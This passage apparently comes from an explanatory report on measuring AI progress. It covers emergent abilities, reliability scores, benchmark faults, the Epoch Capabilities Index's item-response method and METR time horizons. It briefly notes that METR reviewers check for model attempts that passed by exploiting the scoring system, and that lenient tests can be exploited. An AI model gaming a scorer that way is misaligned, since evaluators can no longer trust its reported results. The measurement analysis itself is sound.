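This arithmetic was central to a debate about abilities that appear suddenly in language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and argued that such abilities could not be predicted by extrapolating from smaller models.

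In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of these jumps were an illusion created by the choice of metric. Many of the tasks gave credit only for an exactly correct answer, such as a sum with every digit right. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that improvement looked smooth when the three researchers examined the probabilities the models assigned to the correct answer. The debate concerned improvement with model size rather than over time, but a scoring rule can distort a curve over time in the same way.

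Later work showed that the scoring rule cannot explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) describes tests of models on two multiple-choice exams at different stages of their training. The tests measured accuracy, the probability given to the right answer, and the Brier score, which is the squared error of the predicted probabilities. The last two are continuous, so they should have improved smoothly if the scoring rule alone caused the jumps. But all three began to improve only once the models' error in predicting text had fallen below a threshold.

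*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes that Schaeffer and his co-authors allowed for some real discontinuities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. Researchers have since seen sharp changes in continuous metrics, in the error on individual examples and inside models during a single training run. It is still unclear which sudden changes in behaviour come from real changes inside the model.

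The smoother metric is not necessarily the right one, either. For someone who needs all 20 steps done, going from 12% to 82% is a real and very large improvement, though it does not show that anything sudden happened inside the model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a jump still appears with a continuous score, with different prompts, and when results are broken down by difficulty.

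Short tasks can instead hide progress. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that, under the same assumptions, a model with accuracy p per step has a 50% chance of completing a task of ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% per step adds less than a point to the model's score on a benchmark of single steps, but it lengthens the task it can complete half the time from about 69 steps to 693.

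Real errors are not independent, so these figures are only a guide. In Sinha and colleagues' experiments, accuracy per step fell as tasks went on, partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Reasoning models largely avoided this effect. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that the simple formula is too pessimistic about long texts, because models often correct themselves and most errors come from a few key words.

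### Best performance and reliable performance

A model that can do a task may still fail it on some attempts. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this happens on questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The benchmark has 544 questions in 136 groups, each made up of an original question and three close variants. The researchers, who work at Google, ran every question six times on 18 models and used the results to estimate the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly on four attempts each, for a total of 16 correct answers.

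The best five models answered 96 to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When all 16 answers had to be correct, they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4%. That average would have been about 60% if errors had been random, but each model's failures clustered on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model failed in all six runs, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

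The same releases can therefore produce three different growth curves:

| Score | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of 16 answers correct | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Single try | 85.7% | 93.4% | 96.8% | 97.8% |
| All 16 answers correct | 49.7% | 73.7% | 83.4% | 92.4% |

A curve of best performance would show no progress between these versions, while a curve of reliable performance would show gains of 24 and 9 points. The pattern can reverse when models first begin to solve a type of task. The score for at least one success then rises quickly while the score for consistent success stays near zero.

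The results do not show how often models fail at everyday tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. People answered only 90.8% of the original questions correctly, and nobody tested them on 16 answers in a row.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over 24 months as agents on two benchmarks and found that accuracy had risen a lot but reliability only a little. This gap is partly due to how they define reliability. Their score for consistent outcomes on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always fails gets a perfect 1, and one that succeeds half the time gets 0. An agent's score therefore falls when it goes from never solving a task to sometimes solving it. Their result is evidence that agents remain unpredictable, but the number of tasks that agents can complete every time may still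 have grown quickly.

### Changes in tools and computation

Scores also depend on how much computation a model is allowed to use before it answers. On Humanity's First Exam, Gemini 3.6 Flash's single-try score rose from 55.0% with almost no reasoning to 83.8% at its high setting, and its score for consistent success rose from 8.0% to 44.7%. But Gemini 4 Neon did equally well at its low and highest settings.

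If evaluators switch once from low to high effort, the curve jumps at that date. If they raise the computation allowance every year, the curve gets steeper. The extra computation distorts a curve meant to show progress at a fixed cost, but not one meant to show the best performance available at any price.

Scores can also differ because developers often test their own models with custom software. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes giving every model the same basic command-line setup to make the comparison fairer. A shared setup prevents differences in software from looking like differences between models, though it may underrate a model built to work with other tools.

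### Which tests researchers build and report

Designers usually want a new benchmark to be hard for current models. Humanity's Last Exam explicitly filtered for this, keeping only questions that models had answered incorrectly. Such filtering lowers the scores of the models used for it, partly because some of their failures were bad luck. It doesn't lower later models' scores in the same way, so the first gains on a new benchmark can look too large.

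Designers also tend to replace benchmarks that have saturated, so published curves come mostly from the steep middle of the S-shape. They show one rapid rise after another even if ability grows at a constant rate. Some critics argue that newer tests similarly created the apparent break in 2024.

The choice of test also affects how far apart models seem. VentureBeat reported that leading developers' models scored within 30 points of each other on SWE-Bench Pro, but that the range was 70 points on DeepSWE, a newer coding benchmark. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on SWE-Bench Pro and zero on DeepSWE. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) warns that the gap between American and Chinese models could grow on one metric and shrink on another that seems to measure nearly the same thing.

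DeepSWE also shows that designers can avoid several faults at once. Epoch AI describes the benchmark's 113 tasks as newly written, which limits leakage. The tests check what the code does rather than how the model wrote it, and agents have no internet access. DeepSWE will still saturate, and its tasks may eventually leak, as with any public benchmark.

### Matching faults to checks

Some benchmark faults hide acceleration and others create the appearance of it, so a list of faults does not by itself refute fast growth. A critic who attributes a speed-up to a fault has to show that the fault grew at the right time and by enough to produce it. Someone who blames a slowdown on saturation or errors in the answer key has to show something similar.

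| Fault | Likely effect on the curve | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Flattens the end and can hide acceleration | Compare gaps between top models with the margin of error; add harder tasks |
| Wrong answers or overly strict tests | Lower the level and slope; create an early plateau | Have experts review failures; rescore every model on the sound tasks |
| Lenient tests | Raise the level and lower the slope, unless models get better at exploiting them | Add stricter tests; review successes as well as failures |
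| Leaked questions | Raise the level; growing leakage steepens the curve and can create acceleration | Test for recall; compare scores on newly written tasks |
| Answers found online | Raise scores when agents get access, and more as they get better at searching | Block the internet and project history; review successful attempts |
| Tuning to the test | Raises the level; growing effort steepens the curve | Modify the tasks; use unfamiliar tests of the same skill |
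| Better tools or more computation per answer | Create a jump if changed once, or a steeper slope if increased steadily | Rerun old models with the new setup; report results at a fixed cost |
| Tests chosen because current models fail them | Start the curve low and make the early rise too steep | Run old models on new tests; keep using old tests |
| All-or-nothing scoring | Delays visible progress, then produces a surge | Also score individual steps or give partial credit |
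| Counting the best of several attempts | Shows early progress but hides later gains in reliability | Repeat every task and report how often all attempts succeed |

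## How are many benchmarks combined into one number?

A benchmark can distinguish two models only if at least one of them scores in the middle of the benchmark's range. GPT-2 and the original GPT would both score 0% on FrontierMath, even though GPT-2 is much better. Similarly, o1 and o3 would both score close to 100% on WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning. Models now pass through the middle of a benchmark's range within a year or two, sometimes within months, so tracking progress over a longer period requires many benchmarks that different models took at different times.

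Averaging the scores doesn't work, because a strong model that took only hard tests would look worse than a weak one that took only easy tests. School examiners face the same problem when pupils sit different papers. Item response theory (IRT) deals with it by estimating the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the test-takers together.

### The formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index

The method behind the ECI comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a joint project of Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. They assume that a single equation describes every score:

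score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here m is a model and b is a benchmark. C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is the benchmark's slope, called discrimination in earlier sections. The function σ is the same logistic curve as in the seven-model example. As the link function, it turns the gap between capability and difficulty into an expected score.

Capability and difficulty are on the same scale, and a model should score 50% when the two are equal. The slope is steep if a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, and shallow if they range from trivial to nearly impossible.

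Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and a model needs about 13 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on it. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and the same gain takes about 35 points. ARC-AGI is therefore better for telling apart two models near 145, but it is nearly useless for models far above that level. The formula predicts that models at 164 and 174 would score about 98% and 99.8% on ARC-AGI, a gap that noise could easily hide, and about 82% and 91% on WeirdML.

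Ordinary IRT treats each question as an item, but Ho and colleagues treat each benchmark as one, so the roughly 16,000 questions of MMLU, a general-knowledge test, enter as a single average. They did this because developers often publish only averages, and because Ho and colleagues preferred a wide range of benchmarks to more detail on a few. One drawback is that the weights depend on how designers group questions into benchmarks. Splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would give its questions about twice the influence without adding any new ones.

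### Linking models that never took the same test

The method can compare two models with no test in common, as long as other models connect them. Suppose model A scores 27% and model B scores 73% on test 1, and model B scores 27% and model C scores 73% on test 2.

On a logistic curve with a slope of 1, a score of 27% puts a model one unit below the test's difficulty, and 73% puts it one unit above. B is therefore two units above A. By the same reasoning, C is two units above B, so C is about four units above A.

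If test 2 instead has a slope of 2, each unit of capability has twice the effect on the score, so the same rise from 27% to 73% takes only one unit. C is now one unit above B and three above A. C's lead over A has shrunk by a quarter, even though all four scores are the same as before.

Both slopes fit these four scores equally well, so we can't tell from them which is right. We could find out by giving both tests to a fourth model. Suppose model E scores 88% on test 1, which puts it one unit above B. The slope of test 2 is then 1 if E scores 50% on it, and 2 if E scores 73%.

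A small error in one model's score can change the estimated distance between two other models, though. If E gets 84% on test 1 instead of 88%, and still gets 50% on test 2, the estimated slope of test 2 becomes 1.5 and C's lead over A falls by a sixth, from 4 units to 3.3. The errors partly cancel when the tests have many models in common, but new benchmarks tend to have few results from older models. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most models still score near zero on them, where the curve is almost flat and the scores carry little information.

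### From 1,324 scores to an index

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Testing every model on every benchmark would have given 6,802 scores, so about four fifths were missing. They left out any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

They used these scores to estimate a capability for every model and a difficulty and slope for every benchmark, about 250 numbers in total. The fitting program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, predicts all the scores, and adjusts the numbers until the sum of the squared errors is as small as possible. A mild penalty discourages extreme values. The program doesn't use a model's release date or the computation used to train it, so the upward trend in the results isn't built in.

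The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the equation's predictions, because only the gaps between them matter. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope doesn't change the predictions either. Ho and colleagues fixed the zero and unit by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77, o3 2.51 and GPT-5 2.65.

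The public index converts these numbers to the scale with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 (at its medium reasoning setting, as *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* specifies). Every other model follows from

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C_m − C_Sonnet) / (C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet)

One ECI point is therefore a twentieth of the gap between those two models. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), so it is further above GPT-5 than GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

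Predictions based on one number per model explained 71% of the variation in scores, on average, on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test of working out where a photograph was taken, while some Gemini models showed the reverse. Ho and colleagues read this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google optimise for different things. A specialised model can also get a low ECI despite being excellent in its own field, as Epoch AI warns in its *FAQ*.

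The original error bars were makeshift. Ho and colleagues moved one model's capability away from its best-fitting value until the fit got 5% worse, and reported that distance. This shows how tightly the data constrain an estimate, but it doesn't give the probability that the true value lies inside the bar. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian method, which produces a range of plausible values for every number at once. It made the change to get better-justified uncertainty and direct comparisons between models (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*).

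The new version keeps the same equation but treats each observed score as a noisy reading of the predicted one. Some benchmarks are noisier than others, and the noise shrinks near 0 and 100%. If a benchmark's scores typically differ from the prediction by 10 points when the prediction is 50%, the expected difference is about 6 points at 90% and 2 points at 99%. Epoch AI reports the average of each model's plausible values with a 90% interval. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval because their values are fixed by definition. Every other model's interval therefore describes its position relative to those two.

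On a logistic curve, no finite capability gives a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI enters 100% as 99.9%. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, a score of 99.9% corresponds to a capability about 33 ECI points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% corresponds to about 22. Choosing 99.9% rather than 99% could therefore matter for the best models, which get the most near-perfect scores. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) found that the choice affects the index. Epoch AI limits the problem by requiring at least four scores between 10% and 90% for every model it includes, so no rating rests on near-perfect scores alone.

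Flaws in the underlying benchmarks also affect the index, and developers may publish only their best results. Epoch AI's own test runs and independent leaderboards reduce the effect of this selective reporting. Each update refits the whole index, so a model's ECI can shift slightly even if it hasn't been retested.

### Elo and Bradley–Terry ratings

Chess ratings use nearly the same mathematics. In the Bradley–Terry model, each player has a positive strength s, and

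probability that A beats B = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

A player with strength 3 beats a player with strength 1 three times out of four. Strength is a ratio scale for winning odds, so doubling a player's strength doubles their odds against every opponent, and a player with zero strength would always lose.

Elo ratings are the logarithm of these strengths, stretched so that a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1:

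probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((Elo_B − Elo_A) / 400))

This is the same logistic curve, with base 10 instead of e. One unit on a scale with a slope of 1 equals about 174 Elo points.

The same idea applies to a benchmark if we treat each question as an opponent that the model beats by answering correctly. The model's strength is then its odds of success, as in the exponential column of the seven-model table. Unlike Elo, the ECI lets the slope vary between benchmarks. A 100-point lead in Elo gives the same odds of winning against any opponent, but a 10-point lead on the ECI raises the odds of success more on ARC-AGI than on WeirdML.

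The two methods also need different data. Elo leaderboards for chatbots collect votes from people who compare two answers, while the ECI reuses published scores and costs almost nothing to run. Epoch AI leaves such leaderboards out of the ECI because the index's equation needs scores between 0 and 1.

By being good at chess, people mostly mean winning games, so a scale of winning odds measures roughly the right thing. But answering benchmark questions is only a sign of being good at mathematics or programming.

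### Where the equal intervals come from

Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that the ECI's supposedly equal intervals come from the link function, not from the data. The link function is a logistic curve, which on every benchmark makes the step from 27% to 50% equal to the step from 88% to 95%. By choosing this curve, the researchers assumed, rather than discovered, that both steps take the same improvement in a model.

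Another curve would give other distances. A clipped-linear function is about the simplest alternative. The score rises in a straight line with capability and stops at 0 and 100%. If the line has the same steepness as the logistic curve at 50%, the two compare as follows:

| Rise in score | Gain in capability, logistic | Gain in capability, clipped-linear |
|---|---|---|
| 27% to 50% | 1.0 | 0.9 |
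| 50% to 73% | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 73% to 88% | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 88% to 95% | 1.0 | 0.3 |

The choice between the two curves hardly matters in the middle of the score range, but near the ceiling, the same rise in score represents more than three times as large an advance on one curve as on the other.

Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem if every benchmark has the same curve. The more serious problem is that real benchmarks probably don't. A test might consist mostly of easy tasks plus a few extremely hard ones. Scores would rise quickly to 80% and then slowly, and going from 80% to 90% might take an enormous improvement in capability. The ECI can shift the benchmark's logistic curve and stretch it sideways, but it can't change the curve's shape, so it would underestimate that improvement.

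This matters for measuring growth because the benchmarks change along with the models. Suppose AI progress is slowing while designers make new tests that each cover a narrower range of ability. Scores on each new test would still rise quickly, and someone looking only at the scores could mistake this for steady progress. The ECI can in principle correct for this by giving the narrow tests steeper slopes, as with test 2 in the linking example. But its estimates of those slopes assume that all the curves have the same shape. If they don't, some of the apparent change in the models may come from changes in the tests.

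Examiners face this problem when they link school tests across year groups, which they call vertical scaling. Children's abilities appear to spread out or bunch together with age depending on the method used, and there is little independent evidence to show which pattern is right. This happens even though examiners have far better data than AI benchmarks provide, with hundreds of questions and thousands of pupils answering each one.

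### Equal slopes or order only

One response is to accept a stricter model, the Rasch model, which gives every item the same slope. If AI model B is one unit above AI model A, B's odds of success are 2.7 times A's on every item, easy or hard. The gap between two AI models therefore means the same thing whichever tests are used, just as an Elo gap means the same thing against any opponent. If the slopes differed, the same one-unit gap would multiply the odds by 2.7 on a test with a slope of 1 and by 7.4 on a test with a slope of 2.

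The drawback is that most existing benchmarks wouldn't qualify. ARC-AGI's slope is more than two and a half times WeirdML's, so evaluators would have to drop at least one of them. They would end up with a small set of tests, and a good fit would prove little because they had chosen the tests to fit. They would also still be measuring the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly, which are related to the ability they care about but not the same as it.

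Mokken scaling, by contrast, assumes only that a more capable model is never less likely to succeed, and lets each test have its own curve. It can therefore include almost any reasonable benchmark, but it produces only an ordinal scale. In the linking example, we would learn that C is above B and B is above A, but not whether C leads A by three units or four, so we couldn't use this scale to detect acceleration.

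The ECI uses benchmarks that the Rasch model would exclude. By assuming that all the curves have the same shape, it also provides intervals, which Mokken scaling does not.

The psychologist Joel Michell, a long-standing critic of measurement in his field, has pointed out that such intervals depend entirely on partial success. If the tests were perfectly sharp, every model above a threshold would pass and every model below it would fail, so the results would rank the models without showing how far apart they are. Oddly, then, making the tests more precise would eventually destroy the interval scale. Lewis suggests a possible answer, which is that a perfectly sharp test isn't really better, because a score of 70% carries more information than a bare pass. This answer works only if partial success reflects the model's ability and not just noise in the test.

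### How much of the index survives the objection

The choice of curve has made little difference in practice. Ho and colleagues refitted their model with a clipped-linear function and got an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.868, against 0.864 for the logistic curve. These results give no reason to prefer the logistic curve. The close match is still reassuring, because most models have mid-range scores on at least some benchmarks, and the two curves nearly agree in that range.

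Data can sometimes show which link function fits better. Chess statisticians replaced the normal curve with the logistic one because weaker players won more often than the normal curve predicted. Detecting the difference took a very large number of games between unequal players. A similar test for AI would need reliable scores close to 0 and 100%, where wrong answer keys and lucky guesses distort the results most.

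Lewis also accepts that the broad picture still holds. When he replaced each model's ECI with its rank, the two correlated at about 0.97 and the plots looked much alike. But two series can correlate that highly and still grow very differently. The numbers from 1 to 7 correlate at 0.98 with their squares, though the numbers rise by 1 each time and the squares rise by steps that grow from 3 to 13.

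Ho and colleagues argue that the index also agrees with how experts and users rank the models. It puts GPT-5 above o3, for example, and rates FrontierMath's hardest tier as much more difficult than simpler tests. They found that capability on their scale predicted the logarithm of METR's time horizon with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data. Some of that agreement was inevitable because both measures rise with release date. The comparison with single benchmarks is better evidence that combining them helps, although those figures are based on few models.

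Agreement about rankings supports the order of the models, but Lewis's objection is about the distances between them. In the best-known case where people had an opinion about those distances, they disagreed with the index. Many users thought the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was larger than the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, whereas Ho and colleagues' method made the later step possibly twice as large as the earlier one.

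They offer two explanations. OpenAI released several notable models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, including GPT-4o and o3, so users may have been comparing GPT-5 with those. The estimates for early models are also less reliable, because few benchmarks cover them. Lewis thinks the mismatch needs no special explanation, because the intervals come from a modelling assumption and need not match anyone's sense of progress. The public index now starts in 2023, so it leaves out GPT-3 and the comparison can't be repeated there.

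Users' impressions are a poor measure of the distance between models, so this doesn't show that the index is wrong. It does weaken the claim that equal ECI gains are equally impressive, because people judge impressiveness, and here their judgement went against the index. A safer reading is that equal ECI gains have the same effect on expected scores, given the curve. Read this way, the index still lets an evaluator compare models that share no tests and predict scores on benchmarks that a model hasn't taken.

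### The AECI and the MCI

Anthropic and METR have each built their own index. Anthropic's, the AECI, follows Ho and colleagues' method but uses a different set of tests. It combines public benchmarks with Anthropic's internal ones, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the company's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview. Internal tests are less likely to leak, and Anthropic can add harder ones before the public benchmarks saturate. But outsiders can't check whether a new test favours the skills the company has been training. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used the AECI to study whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's research.

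An AECI of 160 and an ECI of 160 needn't mean the same thing. The two indices use the same equation, but each estimates its slopes and difficulties from its own collection of scores. In the linking example, changing the slope of one test turned a four-unit lead into a three-unit lead. Replacing a large share of the tests could change the distances more.

METR's index, the MCI, is part of its evaluations of public models on work relevant to AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) model it separately from the time horizon in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR's task suite is narrower than the set of benchmarks behind the ECI, but it includes much longer tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the suite's latest update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would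 take people far longer than the original ones. In one of the new tasks, models design AI evaluations and METR's researchers judge the results. A task like this is hard to turn into the kind of automatically scored benchmark that the ECI mostly uses.

METR also records how each model did on each task and has measured or estimated how long the tasks take people, information that Epoch AI lacks for most benchmarks. With results for single tasks, a statistician can fit IRT in its original form, without first averaging hundreds of tasks together. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) does this with 228 METR tasks and 26 AI systems. *BRIDGE* (2026) fits IRT to single tasks from several benchmarks, then uses the tasks with known human times to convert difficulty into minutes. Fitting single tasks removes the arbitrary effect of splitting a benchmark in two, and human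 time measures difficulty independently of which models took the test.

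## Can the length of tasks serve as the measure?

METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, has AI models attempt the same tasks, and estimates how long a task takes people when a model has a 50% chance of completing it. That length is the model's 50% time horizon. If twice the horizon also meant twice the capability, the horizon would be the ratio scale needed to support claims about exponential growth.

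### How METR calculates a time horizon

The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take people a few seconds. *Review Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* describes one of the longer tasks, which takes a specialist about eight hours and involves speeding up a Python program by running it on a graphics processor. Each task is self-contained, and software can check the result.

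METR measures how long each task takes people by paying professionals to attempt it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which limits the influence of one very slow worker. If one person needs 30 minutes and another needs two hours, the task counts as one hour long, whereas the ordinary average would be 75 minutes. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses experts' estimates or the time the task took during quality checks.

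METR then connects the model to software that lets it use tools and runs it six times on each task. Reviewers look for attempts that passed by exploiting the scoring system and check that the model had a large enough budget to finish.

The last step is to fit a curve to each model's successes and failures:

probability of success = σ(β × log2(h / t))

Here t is the time the task takes people, h is the model's 50% horizon, and σ is the same logistic curve as in the ECI. The slope β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The equation closely resembles the ECI's, but a task's difficulty is now the logarithm of t instead of a number inferred from the models' scores.

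Suppose a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6. A 15-minute task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the model's chance of success is σ(0.6 × 2), or 77%. A four-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the model's chance is 23%. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the model has an 80% chance of success. For this model, that is 2.3 doublings below 60 minutes, or about 12 minutes.

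A slope of 0.6 is realistic. In *tdko's Shortform*, the forum user tdo (2025) gave GPT-5's horizons as 137 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, which implies a slope of 0.56.

A 50% horizon describes a model's average success across tasks of that length, not its chance of success on each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is also based on how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

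Many users would care more about a 99% horizon, but METR doesn't report one. In the example above, it would be about 18 seconds. Measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

### How the estimates have changed

METR's first paper on the measure, in March 2025, found that the 50% horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* introduced a larger set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models that had them.

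| | Original version | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of those, timed with people | 6 | 5 |
| Doubling time since 2019, in days | 196 (162–223) | 196, using the original estimates for models before 2023 |
| Doubling time since 2023, in days | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) |
| Doubling time since 2024, in days | 109 | 89 |

The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell by about a fifth between the two versions, although they cover mostly the same models. The new tasks lowered the estimates for older models and raised them for newer ones. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties. The choice of tasks can therefore change the estimated speed of progress here too, even though time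 is a real unit.

The software around a model also matters. METR ran the original tasks on both its old and new evaluation systems, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 122 minutes on one and 164 on the other. For o3 the difference went the other way, from 94 minutes to 78. Both differences are well within the margins of error.

Those margins are widest for the best models. Version 1.1 put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. (METR lowered the figure to 293 in March 2026 after correcting a mistake in its fitting.) *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, explains that few tasks were still hard enough to separate the best models. People had also timed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks, so METR estimated the other 26. METR's *February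 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged that METR needed much longer tasks, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Even measured human times are uncertain, but METR's calculation treats them as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis with that uncertainty included:

- The intervals around the horizons widened by 14%.
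- Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47%.
- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moved them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.
- The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

The last result makes sense, because an error that multiplies every task length by the same factor also multiplies every horizon by that factor, which leaves the doubling time unchanged. The doubling time would change if the errors differed between short and long tasks. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest workers, the long tasks would look too short relative to the easy ones, and growth would look too slow. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test for this and asked METR for it.

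In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published an update with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks frontier models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures apply to work with checkable results, and models did worse on new tasks that require judgement.

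The horizon grows 3.3-fold in a year if it doubles every seven months, and tenfold if it doubles every 3.6 months. Faisal and Newsroom America both give the original doubling time as four months, but the figure in the March 2025 paper was seven. Their figure makes the trend look steadier than it was. It is close to version 1.1's estimate for the period since 2023.

The difference between these rates affects forecasts. In January 2026, Cotra calculated that the long-run trend would take the horizon from Opus 4.5's five hours to a little under 20 by the end of the year. Because growth might have sped up, she raised her median forecast to 24 hours and gave a 20% chance to more than 40. The actual result was about a working week, or 40 hours, which was near the top of her range.

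### Does the difficulty of a task grow with its length?

The time horizon would be a ratio scale of capability only if a ten-hour task required twice as much capability as a five-hour one.

The main objection is that the time people need for a task may rise exponentially with its difficulty. Suppose each step up in difficulty doubles the time, so that tasks at levels 1 to 5 take 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours. A model that masters one more level every seven months then has a horizon that doubles every seven months. The same progress is linear in levels and exponential in hours. On this view, the logarithm of the horizon is the natural measure of capability.

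Research on human test-takers makes it plausible that the length of tasks can serve as the measure. Psychologists commonly model the logarithm of the time someone takes as the difficulty of the task minus the person's ability, so a more able person is faster by the same factor on every task. METR found that its own engineers were about ten times as fast as contractors on tasks from METR's code, but the engineers knew the code, so this doesn't show that they were ten times as capable in general. If METR had timed all its tasks with people who were ten times as fast, every horizon would be a tenth as long, although the models would be the same.

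Taking hours literally also has strange consequences, such as making the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 larger than all earlier progress. The enormous margin of error for Opus 4.6 can't be the whole explanation, because the same thing happened one step earlier. In the original version, the horizon rose from 114 minutes for Opus 4.1 to 289 for Opus 4.5, a gain of 175. Whenever a quantity doubles, it grows by at least as much as it had in its entire history. With a doubling every 3.6 months, AI would match its entire previous progress more than three times a year.

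Someone could accept this without contradiction, but it is hard to reconcile with how people talk about ability. A fluent speaker might take 20 minutes to translate a page that takes a beginner with a dictionary two working days. The beginner takes almost 50 times as long, but few people would say the fluent speaker is 50 times better at the language.

The logarithm has problems too, however. Fithian and Drew Nguyen dropped METR's assumption that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, and estimated the shape of the relationship from the data. They found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Elsewhere the relationship was close to a straight line. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

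In version 1.1, frontier models crossed most of that flat stretch between GPT-4, at about 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 60 minutes. A modest gain in ability could have produced much of that seventeenfold increase, which bears on whether progress sped up in 2024. Nguyen and Fithian's curves predicted held-out results better than METR's, so the unevenness is probably real for these tasks, though a different set of tasks might have its flat stretch somewhere else.

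The horizon does have a clear meaning as a scale of odds. With a slope of 0.6, doubling the horizon multiplies a model's odds of success on every task by 1.8. If the slope were 0.69 for every model, the multiplier would be 2, and the horizon would be proportional to Bradley–Terry strength, with tasks as the opponents. The time horizon is therefore close to the exponential column of the seven-model table, and its logarithm is close to the ability column. METR's timings give the exponential column a familiar unit, but they don't show why that column should be the right measure of capability.

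### The argument from wages

The best argument for using hours as the unit is that employers pay for labour by time. A task that takes a software engineer ten hours is therefore worth about twice as much as one that takes five, even if it isn't twice as difficult. On this argument, the horizon measures economic usefulness, so exponential growth in the horizon is exponential growth in usefulness.

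The difficulty is that wages depend on total hours, while the horizon depends on how long a single task is. METR points out that 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because many workers could do them at the same time. A long task in METR's sense is one that nobody can easily split up, such as debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals another problem.

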